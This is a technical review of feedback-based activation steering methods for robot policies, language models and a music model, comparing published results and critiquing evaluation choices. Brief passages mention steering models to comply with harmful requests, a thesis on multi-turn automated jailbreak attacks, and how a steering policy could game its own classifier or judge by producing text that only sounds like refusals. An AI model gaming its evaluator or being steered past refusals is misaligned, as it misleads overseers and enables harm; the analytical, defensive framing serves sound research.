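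On speed, the learned controller's success rate is 4.75 points higher than the unsteered policy's, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.4 to 9.1 points if we treat the rollouts as independent. However, the 66.5 percent average for the suite with the longest tasks doesn't match the ten task results behind it, which average 58.0 percent, the same as without steering. Using the lower figure reduces the controller's overall success rate to 74.0 percent and its lead to 2.6 points. That lead could easily be due to chance, as could the 2.5-point lead on height.

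Tuning for each task could account for a gain of this size. When Babu and colleagues chose the best fixed strength separately for each task, fixed steering succeeded in 75.6 percent of the height rollouts, more than the learned controller did. Picking the best of several strengths inflates this figure, but the learned controller also benefited from task-specific training. Its results also depended on starting from the PID strengths. Without them, its success rate on speed averaged 71.0 percent, slightly below that of the unsteered policy.

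### SteerAct: steering when one feature's history looks like failure

SteerAct's controller measures only the SAE feature it steers, not task errors such as those in height or speed. To choose this feature, Zhou and colleagues first run the policy 24 times on a task and record which runs succeed. They then compare the features of an SAE that they trained on several tasks together. They select the one whose activation history differs most between successes and failures, relative to its variation within each group.

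The comparison uses the order of the values instead of their size. If a feature's value is 2, then 5, then 3, the pattern is "lowest, highest, middle", and 20, 50, 30 has the same pattern. Three values can occur in six orders. The method counts how often each order appears, both for consecutive values and for every second value, and adds a few statistics such as the share of ties. This gives 18 numbers that describe a run, regardless of how long it lasted or when each movement happened.

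During a new run, SteerAct steers only if two gates are open:

- The support gate opens when the history so far is long enough, and close enough to earlier runs, for a meaningful comparison.
- The failure gate opens when the history is closer to the failed runs than to the successful ones.

The method then predicts the feature's new value for each strength between −10 and 10, in steps of 0.5, and picks the strength that would bring the history closest to the successes.

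Zhou and colleagues tested this on two policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. They used nine tasks from each simulated benchmark, with 200 new rollouts per task, and also ran 90 trials on a physical robot.

| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | SteerAct |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| π0.5, DexJoCo | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin 2.0 | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| Fast-WAM, DexJoCo | 23.3% | 26.8% |
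| π0.5, physical robot | 31.1% | 52.2% |

All five gains are statistically significant when the tasks are pooled. Unlike CTRL-STEER, SteerAct doesn't train a controller on rewards, although it does use success and failure labels to choose its feature. On the physical robot, it also did better than an earlier method for steering SAE features, which reached 40.0 percent, but this difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$).

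Recomputing the strength contributes little to these gains. With both gates in place and a constant strength of 1, π0.5 still succeeded in 75.8 percent of the RoboTwin rollouts, which preserves 6.8 of the 8.7 points gained. The remaining 1.9 points have a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.9 to 4.7. The design partly explains this, because the newest value enters only two patterns and matters only by being above or below three earlier values. Apart from exact ties, the 41 candidate strengths can produce at most four different predictions, so many strengths are equally good by the method's own criterion.

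The timing matters much more, at least on VLABench, a third benchmark, where the researchers removed the gates:

| Steering of π0.5 on VLABench | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 23.63% |
| Strength search without gates | 22.38% |
| Failure gate only | 23.13% |
| Support gate only | 29.88% |
| Both gates | 36.13% |
| Steering allowed after 10 decisions | 24.63% |
| Steering allowed after 20 decisions | 24.88% |

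Without the gates, choosing a new strength at every decision is no better than not steering the robot. Waiting for a set number of decisions before steering hardly helps either. The useful part of the feedback seems to be deciding whether to steer based on how the current run is going.

The study has no control with a random feature or direction, so it is harder to say how much of this gain is due to the particular feature. In the closest substitute, the researchers replaced the order patterns with other summaries of the history, such as average values or the size of changes. Success then ranged from 70.0 to 73.9 percent, so steering doesn't automatically bring the full gain. The selected feature isn't unique either, since steering the best two features raised success to 79.6 percent and steering the best four raised it to 80.0 percent.

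Almost any well-timed push might help a stuck robot, whatever its direction. To test this, researchers could read the selected feature and compute the strength as usual, but push in a random direction by the same amount, as Jin and colleagues did when they scaled features down. If success still rose to about 75 percent, the timing would account for most of the improvement. Where the push is applied does matter, however. When Zhou and colleagues steered a feature in π0.5's action expert instead of its backbone, success was only 70.9 percent on RoboTwin and 33.3 percent on the physical robot, both close to the unsteered rates.

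## Feedback during text and music generation

CTRL-STEER and SteerAct correct their steering between a robot's movements. Feedback methods for text and music usually measure activations, because a language model has no physical state, such as a gripper's height, for a controller to measure. Some of their loops run over the network's layers and restart for every token, while others run over the tokens of the text.

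The timing of the measurement also matters. If researchers measure an error only on example texts and store the correction, every later prompt receives that same correction, so the steering is fixed even if the formula comes from control theory.

### PID Steering measures its errors on example texts

Many steering methods start from two sets of texts, such as harmless and toxic ones. At each layer $k$, experimenters average the activations over each set and take the difference,

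$$r_k = \mu_k^{\text{target}} - \mu_k^{\text{source}} .$$

Common steering methods add a multiple of $r_k$ to the model's activations when it runs on a new prompt. Nguyen interprets $r_k$ as an error, the gap between where the activations are and where they should be. On this interpretation, the multiplier is a proportional gain and the methods are proportional controllers, so they should settle short of their target, as the gripper did.

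The argument tracks the average error from layer to layer. Reduced to a single number, it is

$$e_{k+1} = a\,(e_k - u_k) + w ,$$

where $u_k$ is the push, $a$ is how strongly a layer passes on a difference, and $w$ is the error that the layer would add even if the push had removed the current one. Take $a = 1$, $w = 0.2$ and a proportional push of $0.5\,e_k$. The error settles where $e = 0.5\,e + 0.2$, which is 0.4. A gain of 1 reduces it to 0.2, but no proportional gain removes it. As with the gripper, an integral term can, at least for the part of the disturbance that a push can reach.

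PID Steering therefore applies the three terms of a PID controller to the differences $r_k$. Suppose the differences along some direction are 2, 1 and 0.5 at three successive layers, and the gains are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A proportional controller would push by 0.5 at the third layer. PID Steering pushes by

$$1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (2 + 1) + 0.1 \times (0.5 - 1) = 1.95 .$$

In the sequential version, researchers apply the pushes at earlier layers to the example texts before they measure the next difference. This is a feedback loop, but it finishes before anyone enters a new prompt, so a polite prompt and an abusive one both receive the same stored push of 1.95. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) call the result effectively open-loop for this reason in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. The stability proofs concern the average error over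 the examples and do not guarantee anything about a particular new prompt.

Nguyen tested PID Steering on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. A classifier flagged 4.17 percent of Gemma-2-2B's unsteered continuations as toxic. With Mean-AcT, the proportional method that PID Steering extends, it flagged 0.68 percent, and with PID Steering 0.51 percent. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 5.80, 1.21 and 0.72 percent. In both models, the mean difference accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and the terms PID Steering adds account for the rest. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by one to two points with either method. In another experiment, which steered models to answer harmful requests, PID Steering also scored a few points higher than the mean difference alone, for example 92.7 against 90.4 percent on Qwen2.5-14B.

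The extra gain on toxicity did not replicate when Skifstad and colleagues reran both methods. On Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT did better (0.50 percent toxic outputs, against 0.86 percent for PID Steering), and on Llama-3-8B the two did equally well. They were promoting a rival method and tuned these baselines themselves, but they had no obvious reason to favour Mean-AcT over PID Steering.

### A regulator that measures the current prompt

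The method of Skifstad and colleagues, Activation-LQR, does use measurements from the run. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard controller that weighs the squared error against the squared size of the pushes and finds the best compromise over a whole sequence of steps. The steps here are the layers. The preparation happens once:

1. Compute the mean difference between example activations at each layer, and split it into its length $\mu_k$ and a direction $v_k$ of length one.
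2. Compute each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output.
3. Work backwards from the last layer to compute a gain matrix $K_k$ for each layer.

When the model runs, the controller reads the activation $z_k$ of the latest token at each layer. It measures how far the activation extends along $v_k$, compares this with a target $\beta_k^*$ (a chosen multiple of $\mu_k$), and adds

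$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)\, K_k v_k .$$

Suppose $v_k = (1, 0)$, the target is 2, and $K_k v_k = (0.6,\ 0.2)$. A prompt with the activation $(0.5,\ 2)$ has an error of 1.5 and receives a push of $(0.9,\ 0.3)$. A prompt with the activation $(1.8,\ 2)$ has an error of 0.2 and receives a push of $(0.12,\ 0.04)$, whereas PID Steering would push both prompts equally far.

The Jacobians let the controller account for how later layers will amplify or shrink a deviation. Suppose there is one layer acting on a single number, with equal weights on the remaining error and the push. If the layer doubles deviations, a deviation of 1 would grow to 2 without a push. The best push is 1, which leaves an error of 1. If the layer halves deviations, the same deviation would shrink to 0.5 without a push, and the best push is only 0.25.

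Jacobians depend on the input, and recomputing them for every token would take far too long. Skifstad and colleagues therefore reuse the stored gains, arguing that a layer's Jacobians are similar for different inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in Gemma-2-2B reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, but only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for related prompts. The loop therefore measures the error on the current prompt but corrects it using an approximation that is rather rough in the middle layers. It also has no memory across tokens.

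Skifstad and colleagues built another baseline to find out what each part contributes. It is a PID controller that uses the same measured error as Activation-LQR but no Jacobians. The table gives the percentage of continuations a classifier flagged as toxic.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID Steering (stored) | PID, error measured during the run | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
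| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Measuring the error during the run made almost no difference on Gemma and Llama, but a large difference on Qwen, where the stored vectors had no benefit. The two PID versions also define their targets differently, so this is only an approximate test of feedback. It suggests that on Gemma and Llama, nearly all of Activation-LQR's lead over PID Steering comes from better gains rather than feedback. The study lacks the control that would settle this, a fixed version of the regulator that keeps $K_k v_k$ but replaces the measured error with its average over example texts.

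Activation-LQR also has side effects, so its edits are not very selective. Gemma's text became noticeably less natural, judging by its perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it), which rose from 8.95 to 12.26. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Activation-LQR raised Qwen-2.5-14B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53.2 to 76.3, compared with 61.5 for the PID controller with measured errors. But the model's MMLU score fell from 78.8 to 71.7, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 lost just as much.

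The TruthfulQA results for PID Steering itself are best ignored. Its truthfulness and informativeness scores, including error margins, are identical for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so at least one set was presumably copied by mistake.

### Small edits that vanish: the top-k cut-off in a music model

In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) study feedback over tokens with SAE features. They steer the Multitrack Music Transformer toward higher or lower notes, or longer or shorter ones. The model composes orchestral music note by note and specifies each note's position, pitch, duration and instrument. The SAE has 4,096 features, and a top-k rule keeps at most 128 of them active.

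The steering method edits the sparse code $z$ instead of the activation. It adds a vector $v$, multiplied by the strength $\alpha$, to $z$, applies the top-k rule again, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. The second top-k step causes a problem for weak edits.

Suppose $k$ is 2, the code is $(3, 2, 0)$, and we want to introduce the third feature. Adding it with a strength of 1 gives $(3, 2, 1)$, but the top-k rule keeps only the two largest values, which returns the code to $(3, 2, 0)$ and undoes the edit. The same happens at any strength below 2. At 2.5, the code becomes $(3, 2, 2.5)$ and then $(3, 0, 2.5)$, so the third feature appears at its full value and the second drops out. An experimenter who raises the strength gradually would see no effect at first and then two abrupt effects, one of them on a feature that nobody meant to change.

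This is a drawback if the music is supposed to change smoothly. Prokopiou and colleagues therefore use a PID controller to set the strength at each step. The controller measures the average value of the 32 features with the largest weights in $v$ and compares it with a target that rises over 64 steps.

The toy example shows how the integral term gets the strength past the cut-off. Suppose the target for the third feature is 2.5, the proportional gain is 0.5 and the integral gain is 0.2, with no derivative term. While the feature is missing, the error is 2.5 and the proportional term gives a strength of 1.25, which is below the cut-off. With this term alone, the feature would never appear. The integral term adds $0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$ at each step, so the strength rises from 1.25 to 1.75 to 2.25. At the third step the strength is above the cut-off and the feature appears. The error then drops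 to 0.25, which reduces the strength to 1.625, and the feature disappears again. It comes and goes until the seventh step, when enough error has accumulated to keep it in place, and the strength settles at 2.5.

In the study, the average over 32 features changed much more smoothly than this, perhaps because the features passed the cut-off at different times. But the problem comes from how the method edits the code. Adding a decoder direction directly to the activation needs no second top-k step, so even a small strength has some effect. The study doesn't compare the controller with this simpler solution.

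### What the music controller gained

The main results for raising the pitch come from 40 pieces per condition:

| Steering | Average strength | Average pitch (semitones) | Fréchet Music Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.79 | 381.5 |
| Fixed | 3.00 | 72.30 | 487.7 |
| PID controller | 1.15 | 72.65 | 461.9 |

The Fréchet Music Distance measures how much generated music differs from a reference collection, here 4,474 orchestral pieces. A separate music model converts each piece into a vector, and the metric compares the mean and spread of the generated pieces' vectors with those of the collection. The controller's distance is 5 percent lower than that of fixed steering, at almost the same pitch. Both methods raise the distance compared with the unsteered model, but the controller raises it by about a quarter less.

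However, fixed steering used a strength of 3, more than two and a half times the controller's average. A weaker push would be expected to distort the music less, with or without feedback, and the study reports no fixed strength of 1.15 for pitch. It does include a comparison at similar strengths for longer notes, and there fixed steering did better:

| Steering toward longer notes | Average duration (ticks) | Notes that fit one scale |
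|---|---|---|
| None | 7.99 | 94.1% |
| Fixed, strength 0.5 | 12.33 | 95.1% |
| Fixed, strength 1 | 21.19 | 91.3% |
| PID controller, average strength about 1 | 18.87 | 84.7% |

At a strength of 1, fixed steering lengthened the notes more than the controller did and kept more of them in one scale. Prokopiou and colleagues attribute the controller's weaker results to variation in its strength within a piece. The result for a strength of 0.5 is also surprising, because they say edits with strengths below 1 vanish. One explanation is that $v$ also has negative entries, which weaken features that are already active, and a feature doesn't have to pass the cut-off to be weakened.

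The settings also raise doubts about how much the integral term responds to the error. The controller caps the accumulated error at 10 and multiplies it by 0.05, so this term can add at most 0.5 to the strength. For pitch, the average strength was 0.66 with only the proportional term and 1.14 with both. The integral term therefore contributed close to its maximum on average, and it was probably at its cap for most of each piece, where it adds a constant. Since the proportional gain is 1, the figures also imply that the average error was still about 0.64, compared with 0.66 without the integral term, although an integral term is supposed to remove such an error. This assumes that the strength rarely hit its limits of 0 and 3. A fixed strength that is raised gradually at the start would probably do nearly as well.

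The controller's lead of 26 in distance may also be due to chance. The unsteered model's distance was 381.5 in the pitch comparison but 412 to 418 in the study's other pitch experiments, which also used 40 pieces per condition. If different random samples account for this gap, chance alone can shift the distance by more than 26. The controller also did better on another quality score, which adds up deviations in harmony and rhythm (0.45 against 0.64, lower is better). But six runs of the controller with the same settings scored 0.07, 0.45, 1.09, 1.24, 2.13 and 3.54, so a difference of 0.19 is little evidence of better quality. The effect on pitch is much more stable, with averages between 72.7 and 73.6 semitones in all six runs.

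Prokopiou and colleagues also steered pieces away from their original pitch and back again. They say this is impossible with a fixed strength, and compare it with switching the steering off, after which the music returned less of the way to its original pitch. A preset schedule that reverses the steering at the right moment would be a fairer comparison, since it also needs no measurements.

### Choosing a different feature for each token

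The music controller varies the steering strength, while *Control Reinforcement Learning* varies the feature and uses a strength chosen in advance. A small policy network takes the activation at one layer of Gemma-2-2B as input and selects a feature, and the method adds that feature's decoder direction. Apart from a small starting set, the policy can only choose features that have already been active in the current text. The researchers trained a separate policy for each benchmark, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a refusal and 0 otherwise.

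On MMLU, the policy raised accuracy from 52.1 to 55.4 percent. Most of this gain came from better answer formatting rather than knowledge. The unsteered model often answered with an asterisk or a blank instead of A, B, C or D. Restricting its output to the four letters raised its score to 55.2 percent, and the policy's best result was only 0.36 points higher.

The model also outputs just one token per MMLU question, so there is no loop over tokens. The policy makes one choice, the model gives one answer, and nothing feeds back. The same is true of BBQ, a test of social bias. On HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, the model generates 32 tokens. The researchers compared the policy with simpler choices of feature on these two benchmarks:

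| Benchmark | Unsteered | Random feature | Most active feature | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 60.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| HarmBench, requests refused | 41.5% | 45.4% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

On BBQ, only the learned policy helps, which is decent evidence that the choice of feature matters. On HarmBench, pushing whichever feature is most active works nearly as well as the policy, and even pushing a random feature gives half of the gain. The unsteered refusal rate there varied by about 9 points between three runs, which is more than the improvement from steering. So the clearest success is on BBQ, a task without a loop. The longest texts are solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K, with up to 1,024 tokens, and on these the policy raised the score from 54.6 to 55.7 percent.

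None of these baselines tests the best fixed alternative, which is to choose one feature using training questions and push it at every token. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much choosing the feature again each time helps. The features' labels are also a poor guide to their effects. The researchers found that a feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped the model solve a speed calculation, while one for mathematical notation failed on some arithmetic.

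A 2026 master's thesis in electrical engineering used feedback over several tokens to protect the same model against jailbreaks. In each attack, an automated agent tried over several turns to persuade the model to answer harmful requests. The model resisted 48 percent of these attacks with the controller, up from 29.2 percent without steering. It failed to comply in 3.3 percent of harmless conversations, up from 2.1 percent, so the effect was fairly selective. Both comparisons are with the unsteered model, so they don't show whether feedback works better than a fixed push. The public abstract doesn't state which variable the controller measures, and the full text is under embargo until May 2029.

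### A strength that changes without feedback

Steering can also vary over time without measuring anything. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that pushing an SAE feature at a high constant strength made Gemma-2-2B write "Since Since Since" without end. A weaker constant push kept some of the model's accuracy on maths problems but was still not the best option. Xie instead lets the strength decay with the number $t$ of generated tokens:

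$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + \omega t)^{m}} .$$

With $\alpha_0 = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $m = 3$, the strength is 400 at the first token, about 119 at the second, 50 at the third and 3 at the ninth. This is fixed steering under a preset rule, although Xie calls it adaptive. The strengths are the same for every problem and would keep falling at the same rate even if the model got stuck on its second word.

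On GSM8K, steering with this schedule raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 22.3 to 49.1 percent, while adding the single word "to" instead of steering gave 48.7 percent. For Gemma-2-2B, steering raised accuracy from 5.8 to 16.8 percent, and the word "Since" alone gave 16.4 percent. Strong steering that fades within a few tokens apparently does little more than choose the opening words, and the model then continues as it would from any text with that opening. Eight worked examples in the prompt helped much more, raising the larger model's accuracy to 69.6 percent.

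A schedule would also be a good control for feedback experiments. Researchers could record the average strength a controller uses at each step, then apply this sequence to new prompts without measuring anything. If the scores stayed the same, the benefit would come from the timing, and the measurements would be unnecessary. The music controller would suit this test because its strength rises, overshoots briefly and settles. In the SteerAct experiments, waiting for a set number of decisions before steering hardly helped, which suggests that the measurements mattered there.

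### When the sensor is also the judge

A feedback controller might read a toxicity classifier's score after every sentence and increase the steering strength whenever the score is too high. If the classifier also gave low scores to text that avoids certain words, whether or not the text is friendly, the controller would keep increasing the strength until those words were gone. Researchers who scored the final texts with the same classifier would then report near-perfect success. Fixed steering can exploit the same flaw by accident, but a feedback controller adjusts its strength until the score is low enough, so a low score from the classifier that guides it is hardly evidence that the text is less toxic.

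None of the methods with known sensors makes this mistake in its simplest form:

| Method | Measured during the run | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Nothing | Toxicity classifier and two language models as judges |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Activation along a stored direction | Toxicity classifier; truthfulness judges |
| Prokopiou and colleagues | 32 SAE features | Pitch and duration of the notes |
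| *Control Reinforcement Learning* | Activation at one layer | Correct answers or refusals |
| Xie | Nothing | Correct answers |

The music study most clearly separates the outcome measure from the controller's input. Anyone can compute the average pitch from the notes, and the controller never receives it. The study has no listening test, so it doesn't show whether the steered music sounds better.

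A judge can also influence the method before the run, when it is used to tune the settings. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method's settings to do well on the toxicity classifier and on a measure of varied wording. For the toxicity results, MMLU was the only check that played no part in the tuning. They describe perplexity as a blind check too, but they picked the setting with the largest toxicity reduction whose perplexity was still acceptable. MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged in the toxicity experiments but fell by about seven points in the TruthfulQA experiments.

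*Control Reinforcement Learning* uses the benchmark score as the reward, so the same measure both trains and evaluates the policy. This is harmless for maths problems as long as the test questions are new, as they were here, because the researchers want correct answers and a policy can't fake them.

Refusals are easier to fake because the same kind of automatic evaluation determines both the policy's reward and the final score. The model also generates only 32 tokens, so an answer that opens with an apology but would go on to give the instructions could count as a refusal in both training and testing. Longer answers and a second judge not used in training would show whether the policy had learned to produce actual refusals or just text that sounds like them.

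## Steered text scored by a model judge: AxBench and the replies to it

It is harder to measure whether a steered text is about baseball than to measure the pitch of a melody, so researchers usually have a language model judge the text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used such a judge to compare SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several other ways of steering a language model, and concluded that even simple methods steer better than SAEs. Several later studies disputed this result or tried to explain it, and some report SAE scores two or three times as high.

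### How AxBench tests steering

AxBench covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have labelled each feature based on the texts that activate it most. A typical label is "References to rental services and associated equipment". Every concept therefore has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it.

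For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a general set of requests unrelated to the concept. The steered model answers each one in up to 128 tokens. In the SAE condition, they add the feature's decoder direction, scaled by the feature's maximum activation times a factor. They try 14 factors, pick the one that scores best for each concept on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

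AxBench uses fixed steering with rollout evaluation, in the terms of the two-by-two table from the first section. The model writes freely, and the judge scores the text afterwards. The judge's ratings affect the steering strength only before the final test.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: how well it incorporates the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). The judge rates each scale separately, because with a single combined question it usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

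$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Suppose a model steered toward baseball is asked to explain natural selection and writes "species inning pitcher pitcher adapt inning pitcher". The judge might give it 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 0 for fluency. The ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0, so steering harder toward the concept can't make up for broken text. With weaker steering, the text might be clumsy but readable and get 1 for fluency. If the other two scores stayed the same, the harmonic mean would be $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$.

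The lowest score above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1. An average score of 0.2 therefore means that at least 80 percent of the texts scored zero because they failed completely on at least one of the scales. It doesn't mean that a typical text was slightly steered.

### The original ranking

The table gives averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE feature, with ties counted as half. For detection, the last column gives the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it (chance is 0.5).

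| Method | Steering score | Win rate against SAE | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 88.8% | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen on labelled texts | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
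| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt instructing the model to include the concept in its answers, even where it seems out of place. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. All the methods in the table except prompting and the plain SAE feature use up to 144 labelled example texts per concept.

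The mean score of 0.165 implies that at least 83 percent of the texts steered with SAE features scored zero. A difference-in-means direction scored higher on average, but its win rate was only 58.7 percent, probably because both methods failed on many concepts and tied. Prompting scored much higher on the larger model (about 1.07, against 0.71 on the smaller one), but SAE features did no better there.

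Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer well. Wu and colleagues also used the labelled texts to find, for each concept, the SAE feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Choosing features this way raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but left the steering score unchanged. The linear probe, a direction trained only to classify, was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering.

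The score also depends on how a feature is applied. Clamping the feature, as Templeton and colleagues did, scored only 0.088, about half as much as adding its direction. Wu and colleagues suspect that the labels also contribute to the low scores, because automatic labelling tends to describe a feature by single words and miss more abstract patterns.

### Features that detect and features that produce

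Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute SAEs' poor results on AxBench to the choice of features. Neuronpedia's labels describe what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write. Arad et al. define one score for what activates a feature and another for its effect on the output. For both scores, they apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction and take the 20 tokens that direction promotes most directly. The value-vector method ranked tokens for neurons in the same way.

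The input score compares these with the tokens on which the feature is most active. If a feature is most active on "primary" in nearly every example text, and "primary" is also among its top 20, its input score is close to 1.

The output score measures what happens when someone pushes the feature. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and steer strongly with the feature. Among the top 20 tokens, they find the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

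$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 lowers $P$ by only 1 percent, so the output score is nearly the same as the gain in probability. If steering raises the probability of "hair" from almost nothing to 0.81, the score is about 0.81.

Two features of Gemma-2-2B show the difference. A feature in layer 8 that detects the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths doesn't make the model write "primary", and at high strengths the model repeats "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model writes a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

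Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores are typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores are typical of the last third. Arad and colleagues filtered out features with an output score below 0.01, which removed about 60 percent of a random sample. Steering with the remaining features produced more of their top 20 tokens. This is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A rerun of AxBench is a better test because the judge scores the text for the labelled concept.

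### How much of the gain comes from selection

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE condition of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, first with all features and then with only those above a given output score. They took the scores of the other methods from the original study.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
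| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means in AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appears before they select any features. At layer 31, the rerun with all features accounts for three quarters of the total gain. Within the rerun, selecting features nearly doubles the score at layer 20 and raises it by about a fifth at layer 31.

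Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. Their scoring also differs, which seems a more likely explanation. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages. They average each of the three ratings over a concept's five texts and then compute the harmonic mean. Suppose one text ignores the instruction and the next ignores the concept:

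| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the ratings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

This concept gets 0 when each text is scored separately, because neither text does what it should, but 1.2 when the score is calculated from the average ratings. On the same ratings, the second method can never give a lower result than the first. The rerun also used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and less random sampling, and either change could also have moved the scores.

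This makes the comparison with the other methods unfair, because LoRA and difference in means were still scored with the stricter method. Arad and colleagues also say that the selected features at layer 20 reach 90.7 percent of the best comparable method's score, but that figure is the ratio to LoRA. The best method that steers activations at that layer was ReFT-r1, and the selected features reach 87 percent of its score.

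AxBench has one feature per concept, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the test. The remaining concepts may be easier to work into a text, while the other methods had to steer toward all 500. Researchers could check this by scoring LoRA and difference in means on only the remaining concepts. Someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept can use the output score as a warning that its feature won't work, but the score doesn't supply a better one.

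Apart from this change in concepts, the scores within the rerun are comparable with each other, and they support the main claim that features with high output scores steer better. The output score takes little compute, but it would probably miss features that steer well without promoting particular words, such as one for an ironic tone.

### Labels that people chose

*Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench from May 2026, replaces the labels with tags that users gave their own posts, such as "baseball". The posts come from 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. The method treats each SAE feature as a simple classifier that predicts the tag if the feature is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens.

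To match features with tags, the method uses a version of the F1 score, which combines how many of the tagged posts a feature finds with how many of its predictions are right. The ordinary F1 score depends on how common a tag is, so the paper computes the score that a feature would get if the tag applied to one post in a thousand. Suppose feature A is active on 60 percent of baseball posts and 0.1 percent of others, and feature B on 90 percent and 1 percent. With 999 untagged posts for every tagged one, their scores are

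$$A:\ \frac{2 \times 0.6}{2 \times 0.6 + 999 \times 0.001 + 0.4} \approx 0.46, \qquad B:\ \frac{2 \times 0.9}{2 \times 0.9 + 999 \times 0.01 + 0.1} \approx 0.15 .$$

If half of all posts were about baseball, B would score higher instead (0.94 against 0.75). The method ranks a feature that misses some baseball posts above one that is also active on many posts about other things.

It then drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs. The test uses layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, with sparser SAEs than AxBench used. Layer 17 and four of the forums were not used to tune the method.

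With tags from several of the forums, SAE features scored about as high as LoRA, which had reached around 0.6 on this model in AxBench, but still below prompting. These features were clamped, which had been the worse way to apply them in AxBench, so a better kind of edit doesn't explain the gain.

AxBench had already chosen the strength separately for each concept, although the rebuttal presents doing so for each feature as another change. The rebuttal differs in using more data to make the choice. It generated 20 answers per strength and repeatedly used 15 to pick the strength and five to score it, whereas AxBench used five for each purpose. With only five, a single answer that scores well by chance can determine which strength is chosen.

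The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score comes from the original test, with its original concepts and layers. A label like "dinosaur" is much easier to work into an answer than "C/C++ programming syntax elements such as data types, function definitions, and variable declarations", which is one of AxBench's concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, and LoRA might have too if trained on them. The rebuttal therefore shows that some SAE features can reach the score LoRA got on harder concepts, but not that SAEs and LoRA are equally good at the same task.

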